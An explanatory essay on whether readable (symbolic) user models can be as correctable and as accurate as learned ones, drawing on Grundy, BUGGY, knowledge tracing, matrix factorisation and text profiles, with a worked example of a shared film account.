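# Symbolic and learned user models: correctability versus accuracy

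## User models, and what it means for one to be correctable or accurate

A user model is whatever a system stores or computes about one person to predict or serve that person. Streaming services use one to choose the films on the front page, tutoring programs use one to choose the next exercise, and AI assistants store facts about the people who talk to them. Some user models consist of statements that anyone can read, while others consist of numbers that a learning algorithm fitted to data and that have no meaning individually. Readable models seem easier to correct and learned ones seem better at predicting, but it is not obvious that one system can have both advantages.

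User models date back to the late 1970s. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024), a survey of the field, describes one of its first successes, Grundy, a program by the computer scientist Elaine Rich that suggested novels by assigning readers to stereotypes. Early definitions assumed that a user model would be readable. In *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*, Wahlster (1988) defined one as a source of "explicit assumptions" about the user, with a component that adds, updates and deletes entries and keeps them consistent. Wahlster denied that a program had a user model just because it could use a database row reading "26 Jones 32 40" to tell Mr Jones that his bonus was 40. In *Realism about user modelling*, Sparck Jones (1989) required the items in a model to relate to one another, or to general knowledge, in a way that supports predictions.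 *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) still included "explicit" in its definition.

On a strict reading, Wahlster and Kay would not count a bare learned vector as a user model, but Purificato and colleagues include models that machine learning infers from behaviour. The broader definition is more useful for comparing symbolic and learned models, because the narrower one would decide the comparison by definition.

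### One person in three forms

In an invented example, Ruth pays for a film account and likes character dramas and science fiction. While she is away, her housemate watches nine horror films on it. Ruth dislikes horror, but the service records only what the account played, not who watched it.

Account sharing is common. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) describes family members and roommates who share one account even where the provider offers separate ones. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) notes that most recommenders nevertheless treat each account as one person. People still share accounts, and one streaming account in *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) had at least nine users.

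After the nine films, the service might hold any of these:

| Form | Ruth's user model |
|---|---|
| List of statements | likes character dramas: 0.8; likes science fiction: 0.7; likes horror: 0.9 |
| Vector | (0.6, −0.3, 0.5) |
| Text profile | "Enjoys character-driven dramas and thoughtful science fiction, with a strong recent taste for horror." |

The list is a symbolic user model. Each number has a name, as in "has mastered fractions: 0.8". Bayesian knowledge tracing, a tutoring method, maintains this kind of estimate for a pupil.

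The vector, or embedding, is a learned user model. It typically comes from collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in what many users chose to recommend items. Every film has a vector too. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) describes a common design in which the system multiplies the user's vector and the film's vector entry by entry and adds up the results. A horror film with the vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) scores 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.58 for Ruth. The service ranks the catalogue by that score. Real vectors are much longer, and nobody decided in advance what any entry should stand for.

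A text profile is a short description of a user in ordinary language, which a language model usually writes from the user's history. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed that recommenders work from such a text alone. The paper called for the text to be scrutable, meaning short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. According to *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), embeddings still dominate in practice because they make retrieval efficient and often rank well.

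A text profile reads like a symbolic model, but its effect depends on a learned model that turns the sentence about horror into a ranking of films. Ruth can't inspect how it does this.

### Six steps from an error to a lasting correction

Correctability requires more than an edit button. Ruth has to be able to see the error, recognise it as an error, and edit it. Her edit then has to change the output, persist when new behaviour comes in, and leave the rest of the model working. The three forms fail at different points in this sequence.

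| Step | List of statements | Vector | Text profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is visible | Easy, if the service shows the list | Hard | Easy, if the service shows the text |
| The user recognises it | Easy for plain terms | Hard | Usually easy; vague wording can hide it |
| The user can edit it | Easy, within the terms on offer | Hard | Easy, in any words |
| The edit changes the output | Easy, if the ranking uses the list | Easy, for anyone who knows which numbers to change | Uncertain |
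| The change lasts | Easy, if the system protects confirmed entries | Hard, if retraining overwrites it | Hard, if the system rewrites the text from the history |
| Nothing else breaks | Fairly easy | Hard | Uncertain |

Whether users can see their model is partly the service's decision, since a company can keep a readable list in a database that no customer ever sees. Kay wanted users to see more than the bare value. In her example, a reader named Jane asks her personalised newspaper why it chose a story, and Kay's answer was to keep, beside each value, a record of the evidence that produced it. Ruth would be puzzled by "likes horror: 0.9", but "nine films in the fortnight you were away" would show her where the value came from. Showing the model can also compromise privacy. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) presents an editable text profile as a help to users and auditors,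 but warns that such profiles may reveal sensitive preferences. On a shared account, the person reading the profile may not be the person it describes.

Users can see a statement about themselves and still be unable to judge it. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) showed listeners at the streaming company Deezer text profiles of their own taste. One listener could not tell whether the countries named in some profiles were right, because they did not know where all the artists came from. Ruth would spot "horror" at once, but she might well accept "dark, atmospheric stories".

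The clearest advantage of text is that it is easier to edit. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, built a recommender that described its user in template sentences, and users could only remove parts of them. With free text, users can make any change they like. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives the examples of deleting a wrongly inferred dislike and adding an interest in horror films. A vector has no entry for horror, so Ruth would have to alter the history it was computed from. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan point out that a person usually has to change many item ratings before the recommendations shift much.

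Even when a user model can be edited, an edit may not have the intended effect. Steerability is the usual word for how far the output moves in the intended direction when someone edits the user model. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to film profiles stating that the user did not want to see a certain topic. When a language model scored each film against the profile, films on that topic moved down the ranking. When the system instead compared an embedding of the profile with embeddings of the film descriptions, they moved up. A plausible reason is that adding a sentence rejecting horror still makes the profile's embedding more similar to those of horror films. An edit can also fail because of a side channel, which means that the ranking uses information missing from the readable text. For example, Radlinski and colleagues mention in a footnote that the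 2019 recommender used tag weights that its sentences did not contain.

Suppose Ruth deletes the clause about horror and the recommendations improve. In Tan and colleagues' system, the profile is computed from the user's history. If a service reruns a profiler like that every week, the clause will probably come back, because the nine films are still in the history. Radlinski and colleagues suggest keeping preferences that the user stated or confirmed separate from those the system inferred. Ruth's "no horror" could then outrank whatever her housemate plays next.

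Side effects of a correction are easiest to see in the vector. Suppose an engineer notices that horror films tend to have a high third number and sets Ruth's third number to zero. The horror film drops from 0.58 to 0.18, as intended. But a science fiction film with the vector (0.7, −0.1, 0.6) also drops, from 0.75 to 0.45, even though Ruth likes science fiction. In a list of statements, correcting the entry for horror would leave the entry for science fiction unchanged.

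### Four measures of predictive accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how well a system predicts behaviour that the researchers held back when they built the model. The oldest measure is rating error. If the system predicts that Ruth will give three films 4, 3 and 5 stars, and she gives them 5, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 1.0. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, here √(5/3), or about 1.29. Squaring gives more weight to larger errors.

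Most services, though, have clicks and viewings instead of star ratings, and need to rank items well. For example, a system might rank all ten films in a catalogue, and Ruth might then watch only the four at positions 1, 4, 7 and 9.

Recall@k is the share of the relevant films that appear in the top k. Two of the four are in the top five, so Recall@5 is 0.5.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) counts hits too, but gives more weight to those near the top. A hit at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), and NDCG is the sum of these scores divided by the highest possible sum. The hits in the top five of Ruth's list add up to 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would score 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56, so NDCG@5 is 0.56. If the two hits were at ranks 4 and 5, Recall@5 would still be 0.5 but NDCG@5 would fall to 0.32.

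AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant film ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Four relevant and six irrelevant films make 24 pairs, and the relevant film ranks higher in 13 of them, so AUC is 0.54. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one is expected to score 0.5. In tutoring research, AUC is the chance that the system predicted a higher probability of success for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Rendle prefers the other ranking measures for recommendation, because people look only at the top of a list and AUC weights the whole list.

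Accuracy metrics with the same name are not always calculated the same way. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, ran one fixed set of predictions through ten software libraries. All ten gave the same recall, but in the main comparison their AUC values ranged from 0.283 to 0.705. Recall also has a variant. Standard recall cannot reach 1 when there are more relevant items than the k places in the list, so some researchers divide by k in that case. One version of *TEARS* (2024), a recommender that uses text profiles, scores 0.483 on Recall@20 and 0.428 on Recall@50 with Netflix data. A longer list cannot lower standard recall, so those figures must come from the variant.

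Scores also depend on the candidates a model has to rank. Tan and colleagues rank the one product or local business a user chose next against 99 random others, so guessing gives a Recall@10 of 0.10. Sguerra and colleagues mix ten held-out tracks with 1,000 others, so guessing gives about 0.01. Comparing two models within one study is usually sound, but raw scores from different studies often can't be compared.

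### Predicting the account and describing the person

All four measures test predictions of behaviour. None of them tests whether the user model is true of the person.

A correction can make a user model truer but lower its measured accuracy. If Ruth's housemate keeps watching horror on her account, the false statement "likes horror: 0.9" will predict the account's viewing rather well, and measured accuracy will fall once Ruth corrects it. Sparck Jones distinguished the "agent", who operates the system, from the "patient", the person it makes decisions about. On a shared account, the housemate is sometimes the agent while Ruth remains the patient, and a test on held-out viewing does not distinguish between them. Recall may therefore drop after an edit because the edit was bad, or because the test included the housemate's viewing as if it were Ruth's.

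The gap remains when only one person uses the account. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. A model may predict perfectly how much the guest will eat and still be wrong about what the guest wants. Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem for text profiles, where an honest statement of someone's interests may not match what that person later chooses.

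There is some direct evidence that how well a profile describes a user is only weakly related to how well it predicts their choices. In the Deezer study, 64 employees each rated 17 text profiles from 1 to 7 for how well they matched their taste. Twelve were written from the employee's own listening and five from other people's, and employees rated their own higher. Sguerra and colleagues then used the same profiles to recommend music and found only a weak link between a profile's rating and the quality of its recommendations. For one of the three language models that wrote the profiles, there was no clear link. Profiles based on a longer period of listening gave better recommendations with two of the three models, but the length of the period barely affected the ratings. The sample was small and consisted of music company employees, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Descriptive accuracy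 is also harder to score in principle because, as Tan and colleagues observe, a user often has no single correct profile, whereas the next item they choose is a fact.

### Two versions of the tradeoff claim

The claim that correctability and accuracy trade off against each other has a strict version and a practical version, and people who argue about it do not always say which they mean.

The strict version of the trade-off is that making a user model readable always reduces its predictive accuracy. The intuition is that a person can only check a short description, and a short description leaves things out. Radlinski and colleagues concede that a longer summary can capture more about the user but takes more effort to scrutinise. One good counterexample would refute the strict version, and *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (2026) offers a candidate, a recommender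 built from explicit logical rules that outperformed traditional baselines. This result weakens the strict version but doesn't refute it, because the best learned model available may still be more accurate.

The practical version of the claim is that, with present methods, more readable user models are usually less accurate. Tan and colleagues give a reason to expect this: the next item a user picks is a clear training signal for an embedding, while a text profile has no such direct signal. The claim could be true today and false in a few years, and only measurements can show whether it holds.

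Defenders of symbolic models hold that people must be able to read and change what a system assumes about them, and that the loss of accuracy is either small or worth accepting. Defenders of learned models hold that poor predictions serve the user badly, and that behaviour contains patterns no readable list will capture. Others hold that a system can be both correctable and accurate if everything it uses about a person passes through a readable layer, or bottleneck, that its designers also train for prediction.

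## The case for symbolic user models

Defenders of symbolic user models point out that people know things about themselves that a system can only infer. Ruth knows whether she likes horror, so if she disputes the entry "likes horror: 0.9", the service should normally accept her correction. The mistake is also confined to a single entry, so she can correct it without side effects, and anyone who knows how the service turns entries into a ranking can predict the result.

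Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has defended this view since the 1990s. She thinks the strongest reason to let people inspect their user model is that they should feel in control. She also cites the European data protection directive of 1995, which called for an "intelligible form of the data undergoing processing" and any available information about its source. Kay's *Learner Control* adds that inspection can improve the system, because users can catch a program that infers too much from too little evidence, and programmers become more accountable when they know that the person described will read the description.

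People have more authority over some statements about themselves than others. Ruth is probably the best judge of her own taste, but a pupil who says she has mastered fractions may be wrong. Elaine Rich, who wrote the novel-recommending program Grundy, distrusted what people said about themselves, even about their taste.

### Grundy and its stereotypes

Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, cited psychological experiments suggesting that people are poor at reporting their own thinking and describe themselves by whatever sets them apart from the people around them. She also thought long questionnaires would annoy users. Grundy therefore asked a new user for a few words of self-description and inferred the rest.

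Grundy built its model of a user from stereotypes. A stereotype is a set of predictions about one kind of reader, each with a value, usually from −5 to 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The stereotype for a sports person, for example, predicted a taste for thrills of 5 with a rating of 700, and a taste for romance of −5 with a rating of 500. Certain events, such as the user typing a particular word, triggered a stereotype, and Grundy then copied its predictions into the user's model. If two stereotypes disagreed about a numerical trait, Grundy took an average weighted by the ratings. If one predicted a piety of −5 with a rating of 800 and another predicted 2 with a rating of 400, the result would be (−5 × 800 + 2 × 400)/1,200, or about −2.7. Grundy also stored the names of the stereotypes behind each value.

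To recommend a novel, Grundy randomly picked one trait on which it had confidently rated the user as unusual and collected books that suited that trait. It then compared each book with the whole user model and chose the best match. The user model also determined which features of the book Grundy mentioned.

The stored reasons were useful when a recommendation failed. In Rich's sample session, a user named John Greene described himself with words including "Jewish", from which Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religion. It suggested *Earth Angels*, about a woman who trains as a nun and backs out before her final vows. Greene didn't like the sound of it, so the program went through its reasons for the choice, starting with the least certain. He had no complaint about the characters, the romance or the politics, but he was not interested in the relationship of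 man to God. Grundy corrected that part of its user model, and two suggestions later Greene accepted *The Crying of Lot 49*.

Grundy infers someone's politics and interests from the word "Jewish", which is crude, and many people would find it offensive. But anyone who opens Grundy's files can see the inference and delete it, whereas a learned vector could encode the same association without anybody noticing.

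Grundy also shows that corrections to a symbolic model are not always local. When a prediction failed, the program could not determine whether the stereotype was wrong or the trigger had applied it to the wrong person, so it lowered its confidence in both. Because all users shared the stereotypes and triggers, one reader's correction slightly changed the models of later readers. Rich made the changes gradual so that a few unusual users could not distort the system. Even so, after about twenty users the stereotype for men predicted noticeably less interest in suspense and fast plots, because the men who tried Grundy were mostly intellectuals.

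Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. When it used its user models, people said they might like 102 of the 141 books it suggested, or 72%. When it suggested books at random, they said so for 54 of 114, or 47%. However, in the random condition Grundy also chose at random which features of each book to mention, so some of the improvement may have come from better descriptions rather than better choices of books.

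One of Rich's examples counts against her distrust of self-description. Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth said he was definitely not interested, although he fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest. Six of the nine interested users fitted only one. The prediction about him was wrong even though more stereotypes supported it, and only asking him could reveal the error.

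### BUGGY and the cost of writing rules

In tutoring, a symbolic model can describe exactly what a pupil does wrong. In BUGGY (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton treated wrong answers in subtraction as the result of correctly following a slightly faulty procedure, and they called each fault a bug.

A common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A child with this bug answers 45 − 27 with 22, because 7 − 5 is 2 and 4 − 2 is 2. From this diagnosis, a teacher can predict that the same child will answer 83 − 24 with 61, which is much more specific than predicting that the child "will probably get it wrong". The teacher can check the prediction against a page of homework in a minute. The repair is equally specific, since only one step of the procedure needs to change.

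To find the bug, a diagnostic program runs the faulty procedures in its catalogue on the same problems and looks for one that reproduces the child's answers. The choice of problems matters because different bugs can produce the same wrong answer. Another bug, for example, makes children write 0 − n = n but leaves the rest of their subtraction intact. Both bugs give 37 for 40 − 17, but on 45 − 27 a child with the bug about zero will get the correct answer, 18.

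In *Towards a Generative Theory of "Bugs"*, Brown and VanLehn report that BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of precisely defined bugs. They called the catalogue a deliberately ad hoc theory because it could describe errors in almost any terms.

One objection to symbolic user models is that somebody has to write all this down. Grundy had a vocabulary of 153 words by the end of its trial, and it did not recognize "unconventional", "open" or "direct", three of the first words that Greene typed. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes an algebra tutor with a similar problem. Its developers collected student errors from written tests and interviews, and PIXIE could diagnose only the errors in that collection, so people had to go through the unexplained answers afterwards and add new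 rules by hand.

A catalogue can also miss bugs when it is moved to a new setting. *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) describes SUMIT, an arithmetic program based on three years of studies that could diagnose up to 20 bugs for each operation. The most common subtraction bug among children using SUMIT seemed to occur only on the computer, where they lost their place in the middle of borrowing, so a catalogue based entirely on pencil-and-paper work would have missed it.

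People do not have to write a symbolic model's rules by hand. *Using Theory Revision to Model Students and Acquire Stereotypical Errors* (Baffes and Mooney, 1992) starts from correct rules and has a program revise them until they reproduce a student's mistakes. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) objects that hand-written rules for errors do not extend to new procedures or unfamiliar misconceptions. Its system works out how a student has wrongly combined basic skills, and on data from about 300 students it reproduced 86% of the answers that contained clear systematic mistakes. Both methods produce explicit procedures, so the work of writing rules by hand is a problem for the early systems more than for symbolic models in general.

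### Self's intractable problem

Even with automatic rule-writing, the number of possible pupil models is another difficulty. In PIXIE, a model of a pupil is an ordered sequence of correct and faulty rules. In Moore and Sleeman's example, three rules, two of which have one faulty version each, give four possible models, or eight if the order of the first two rules matters. Ten rules with two faulty versions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations before considering order. PIXIE generated its models in advance and ran out of memory as the collection of rules grew, which prevented the developers from adding faulty rules that might have improved its diagnoses. They responded by ruling out combinations that could never produce a different solution.

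John Self, a British researcher in AI and education, thought the problem went deeper than memory. In *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*, a 1990 paper that began as an invited talk in 1988, he argued that a full model of a student would require answering questions from most of cognitive science, including how people plan, remember and differ from one another. He still thought tutoring programs could use much less complete models, and suggested how.

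Self advised designing the interaction so that students give the program the information it needs and it does not have to guess. He recommended diagnosing a misconception only if the program would teach differently as a result. He also wanted programs to treat students' ideas as beliefs that might have reasons behind them, and to act as fallible collaborators instead of being presented as all-knowing.

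This is a strong objection to the hope that a program could work out everything in a student's head without asking, but a much weaker one to readable models, because a student can only supply or dispute information that the program expresses in terms the student understands. Kay cites Self's paper to support the idea that access to the model can help learners reflect and plan.

PIXIE already did some of this. When a pupil's wrong answer matched a known faulty method, the program displayed that method and asked whether the pupil had worked in a similar way. If the pupil agreed, PIXIE explained the error. If not, it dropped the diagnosis and taught the correct method again. When several methods fitted the answer, a later version also used the pupil's written steps and, if necessary, asked the pupil to rework the problem in more detail. But Moore and Sleeman found that this could give pupils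 a lot to read, and that pupils often rejected the displayed method. Pupils can know how they solved a problem and still not recognise their method in the program's notation. Moore and Sleeman wanted the displayed steps to resemble each pupil's own style more closely.

### Whether a diagnosis helps the pupil

Self's advice not to diagnose what one cannot treat raises the question of whether knowing a pupil's bug improves the teaching. *Studies of Diagnosis and Remediation with High School Algebra Students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) found that it did not. According to Nicolson's summary, human tutors taught some students by identifying the error and explaining why it was wrong, and taught others by explaining the correct procedure again, regardless of the type of error. Both groups did better than students who received no help, but neither method worked better than the other. The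 researchers concluded that for procedural skills of this kind, a conventional teaching program would be as effective as one that modelled the student.

This weakens the case for symbolic user models. If teachers get the same results without the diagnosis, it matters little that a pupil can read and correct it.

Nicolson replied with an experiment on a class of nine-year-olds. He split them into two groups with similar scores on a subtraction test, and each child had two half-hour sessions with SUMIT. One group used a version that diagnosed errors, and the other a version that did not. On a later written test, the diagnostic group had improved by 0.75 standard deviations and the other group by 0.30. That difference was not statistically significant, but the diagnostic group had a significantly larger reduction in bugs.

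The result is weaker than it looks. Nicolson acknowledges that it came from one school and one task, that a few children produced most of the effect, and that SUMIT itself helped more than the diagnosis did. The comparison was also uneven. After a mistake, children in the diagnostic group saw a specific hint, such as a reminder to add the number they had carried. The others saw "Bad luck, please try again", and normally got an explanation of the correct method only after three errors on the same sum. Sleeman and colleagues, by contrast, compared two full explanations. Nicolson showed that a diagnosis can make quick feedback more useful, but not that it works better than good reteaching.

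The objection is much weaker against models that guide other decisions. A tutor choosing the next exercise needs an estimate of what the pupil already knows, even if it explains every mistake in the same way.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995, makes that estimate without trying to identify bugs. It grew out of their work on cognitive tutors. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues explain that all teaching in these programs refers to an explicit model of the skill, which can solve the problems in the ways that students should. The model breaks the skill into rules, and knowledge tracing estimates the probability that the student has mastered each one.

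Call this probability L. Three other numbers describe the skill:

- The slip rate, s, is the chance that a pupil who has mastered the skill answers wrongly.
- The guess rate, g, is the chance that a pupil who has not mastered it answers correctly.
- The learning rate, t, is the chance that a pupil who has not yet mastered it does so during the exercise.

After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to update L:

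After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

After a wrong answer: L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

It then allows for learning during the exercise:

L″ = L′ + (1 − L′)t

The chance that the next answer is correct is:

L″(1 − s) + (1 − L″)g

Suppose the probability that a pupil has mastered adding fractions is 0.40, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. She answers a question correctly. A pupil who has mastered the skill would do so with probability 0.90, and one who has not, with probability 0.20, so the probability that she had already mastered it rises to L′ = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. Including the chance that she has just learned the skill gives L″ = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. The probability that she gets the next question right is then 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.20, or about 0.75.

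But her teacher knows that her brother helped her, and resets her mastery estimate to 0.10. The predicted chance that her next answer is correct falls to 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27.

| Event | Mastery | Chance that the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Correct answer | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Teacher resets mastery | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Correct answer after the reset | 0.43 | 0.50 |
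| Another correct answer | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With these settings, the prediction is always 0.20 + 0.70 × mastery, so the teacher can calculate the effect of any reset before making it. A reset for fractions does not change the estimate for decimals. These properties make symbolic models appealing, although neural networks may predict pupils' answers better.

In the last two rows of the table, two more correct answers take mastery back above 0.79 and almost erase the teacher's correction. This is useful if the teacher was too pessimistic, but it is a limitation if the brother is still helping. The 0.10 enters the equations like any other starting value, and there is no record of who set it or why. A pupil also cannot correct the slip, guess and learning rates, which developers usually estimate from many pupils' answers and which the data may not determine.

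### Keeping the evidence

Kay's scrutable models keep the information that knowledge tracing discards. Her research group at Sydney calls the method accretion, because new evidence is added to the old without overwriting it. The *Introduction* to Personis, a later software framework of this kind, describes two basic operations. An application uses "tell" to add a piece of evidence to one part of the user model, along with its source, type and time. It uses "ask" to request a value, which the framework computes only then, using a rule called a resolver to interpret the evidence the application has permission to use.

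In Ruth's case, the part of the model for horror might contain nine viewings from the video player and one statement from her settings page, "I don't like horror." A resolver that puts explicit statements first would return that she dislikes horror, while one that counts recent viewings would return the opposite. Either way, Ruth can see which evidence led to the result, and her statement stays in the model after her housemate watches another film. She can also find out what the model would have implied on any given past date.

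Personis keeps Ruth's correction but does not necessarily apply it. An application can choose among the permitted resolvers, so her correction is certain to prevail only if every permitted resolver gives it priority. People's authority over statements about themselves therefore depends on a rule that most of them will never look at, though the rule is explicit, so someone can check it.

Kay considers several objections to giving people this much control, including that they might enter false information, deliberately or by misjudging themselves. She answers that the system should use its evidence records to distinguish what a learner volunteered from what it observed while the learner was solving problems. A tutor could then accept what a pupil says about her goals but use her test answers to judge her mastery of fractions. Kay adds that users always have some control. For example, some users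 of WEST, an early educational game with a built-in coach, stopped trying to play well and made moves to find out how the coach worked.

Another worry is that inspecting a user model takes effort and distracts from learning. Kay accepts that many people will not want to do it often, and that companies may prefer to spend their money on attractive animations. Readable terms can also be obscure. A pupil who finds an entry for "minuend" in her model cannot correct it unless she knows that the word means the number being subtracted from, so the system must also explain its vocabulary. There is some evidence that people can cope. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports a small qualitative evaluation in which participants could generally understand and control how a teaching system adapted to them, though it also found serious difficulties.

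Kay replies that control must be available when people want it, even if they rarely use it. She considers it essential especially for the learner model, which holds personal information and may last for years across many programs. Kay and Kummerfeld (2023), in *From data to personal user models for life-long, life-wide learners*, extend the idea to a "Personal User Model for Life". An error in such a model could persist across programs for decades, so even a person who looks at it once a year would have good reason to want it to be readable.

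## The case for learned user models

A list of statements about a person can only use the terms that somebody chose for it. The internet radio service Pandora, for example, relied on trained analysts to score every song on hundreds of musical characteristics. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) contrasted this approach with collaborative filtering, which needs no such profile. Collaborative filtering works for any kind of item, captures aspects of taste that are hard to describe, and is generally more accurate than matching people to item descriptions. They conceded that it struggles with new users and new items, for which it has no behaviour to learn from.

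Defenders of learned models argue that behaviour contains regularities that nobody has named and that people may be unable to report about themselves. Sorting films into horror, comedy and drama discards those regularities, whereas a model fitted to what people watched can keep them. Such a model also keeps learning. If it is wrong about a user, their next few choices will provide evidence of the mistake without them having to open a settings page. Kay accepted that many people will rarely inspect their user model, so an error that only the user can fix may last for years.

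### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation starts from a table with a row for every user and a column for every film. Most cells are empty, because most people have rated few films. The method gives each user a vector p and each film a vector q, often with 20 to 100 numbers each, and fills an empty cell with the same sum of products that gave the horror film its score for Ruth:

predicted rating = q · p

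To find the vectors, it minimises this quantity over all the known ratings r:

Σ [(r − q · p)² + λ(‖q‖² + ‖p‖²)]

The squared term is the prediction error. The other term, known as regularisation, penalises large numbers in the vectors so that a handful of ratings cannot push a vector far from zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. One common procedure solves for the user vectors with the film vectors fixed, then for the film vectors with the user vectors fixed, and repeats.

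In practice, the vectors only have to account for what simple averages don't explain. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most people. His predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 before the vectors adjust it. Their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from factorisation.

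Once the film vectors are fixed, there is a direct formula for the vector of a new user, or of an old user whose ratings have changed. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, write it as:

p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr

Q has one row for each film the user has rated, r lists the ratings, and I is the identity matrix. The ratings are the formula's only input from the user, so Ruth can change her vector only by changing her ratings.

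### Ruth's account in two dimensions

In a simplified version of Ruth's account, each film vector has two numbers, one for horror and one for comedy. Every horror film is (1, 0) and every comedy is (0, 1). The housemate has watched nine horror films on the account, and Ruth has watched one comedy. Each viewing counts as a rating of 1, a dislike counts as −1, and λ is 1. The formula then reduces to the sum of the ratings on each axis divided by one more than the number of rated films on that axis.

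| What happens | Horror | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine horror views and one comedy view | 9/10 = 0.90 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Ruth dislikes one further horror film | 8/11 = 0.73 | 0.50 |
| She dislikes three | 6/13 = 0.46 | 0.50 |
| She dislikes nine | 0/19 = 0 | 0.50 |
| She deletes five of the nine views instead | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.50 |
| She deletes all nine views | 0/1 = 0 | 0.50 |

One dislike has little effect because the formula weighs it against nine viewings. Ruth has to dislike three horror films before comedy scores higher than horror, and nine before horror reaches zero. Deleting the nine views brings horror to zero immediately, but only if she finds all of them. If she deletes five, horror is still at 0.80, because the four remaining views all count in its favor.

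The model is also slow to correct itself in this example. If Ruth gives no feedback and just watches comedies, she has to watch ten in total before comedy overtakes horror, and horror stays at 0.90 throughout. A model that discounts old behaviour does better. If the weight of each viewing halves every month and nobody plays another horror film, horror falls to 0.82 after one month and 0.36 after four. Koren and colleagues let user vectors change over time, and they recognised that the person giving a household's ratings can change too. But they also suggested giving more weight to repeated behaviour than to one-off events, which would make nine horror films in a fortnight count as especially good evidence of Ruth's taste.

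None of this helps while the housemate is still watching, because more learning then makes the error about Ruth worse.

The axes in a real model are not labelled. Koren and colleagues fitted their model to Netflix ratings and found horror films and lowbrow comedies at one end of the most important axis, and serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads at the other. On an axis like that, the housemate's viewing would add horror to Ruth's recommendations and also pull her vector away from the dramas she likes. Disliking a horror film would also count against some comedies. Koren and colleagues could interpret this axis because they knew the films, but they warned that other dimensions may be completely uninterpretable. Researchers have since looked for ways to extract named features from such vectors.

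### Deep knowledge tracing

Basic matrix factorisation ignores the order of events, which matters a lot in teaching. A pupil who gets three questions wrong and then three right has probably learned something, while one who does the reverse may be tired or guessing.

Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, used a recurrent neural network to model such sequences, without asking experts to encode their knowledge of the subject. The network keeps a vector for each pupil, called the hidden state, and updates it after every answer. In the basic version, which *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) sets out, the calculation is:

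new state = tanh(W × latest answer + U × old state + b)

chances of success = σ(V × new state + c)

The "latest answer" is a code for an exercise and its result, such as "adding fractions, correct". The functions tanh and σ keep the numbers within fixed ranges. The second line gives a probability of success for every skill in the course. Training on many pupils' records adjusts W, U, V, b and c until the predicted probabilities match what the pupils did next.

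Piech and colleagues used a more elaborate network, whose units hold their values until something in the input changes them. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (*How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, 2016) calculated that such a network needs about 250,000 adjustable numbers for 50 skills, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing needs 200. They suggested four regularities that the extra flexibility could capture and that the classic Bayesian model misses.

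Recent answers are especially informative, partly because a pupil who was distracted on the last question is probably still distracted. The order of practice matters too, since people often learn better when they alternate between skills than when they finish one before starting another. Some skills are related, so progress in one predicts progress in another. And some pupils do better at everything. In one data set, pupils' accuracy on the skills they had studied so far had a correlation of 0.39 with their accuracy on the next skill.

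The last two regularities cast doubt on an advantage of the symbolic model. Resetting a pupil's mastery of fractions leaves the estimate for decimals unchanged, which makes the correction easy to understand, but only because the model doesn't use evidence about fractions to estimate mastery of decimals. Learning these regularities may not require a neural network, however, since Khajah and colleagues' extended Bayesian model predicted about as well as one.

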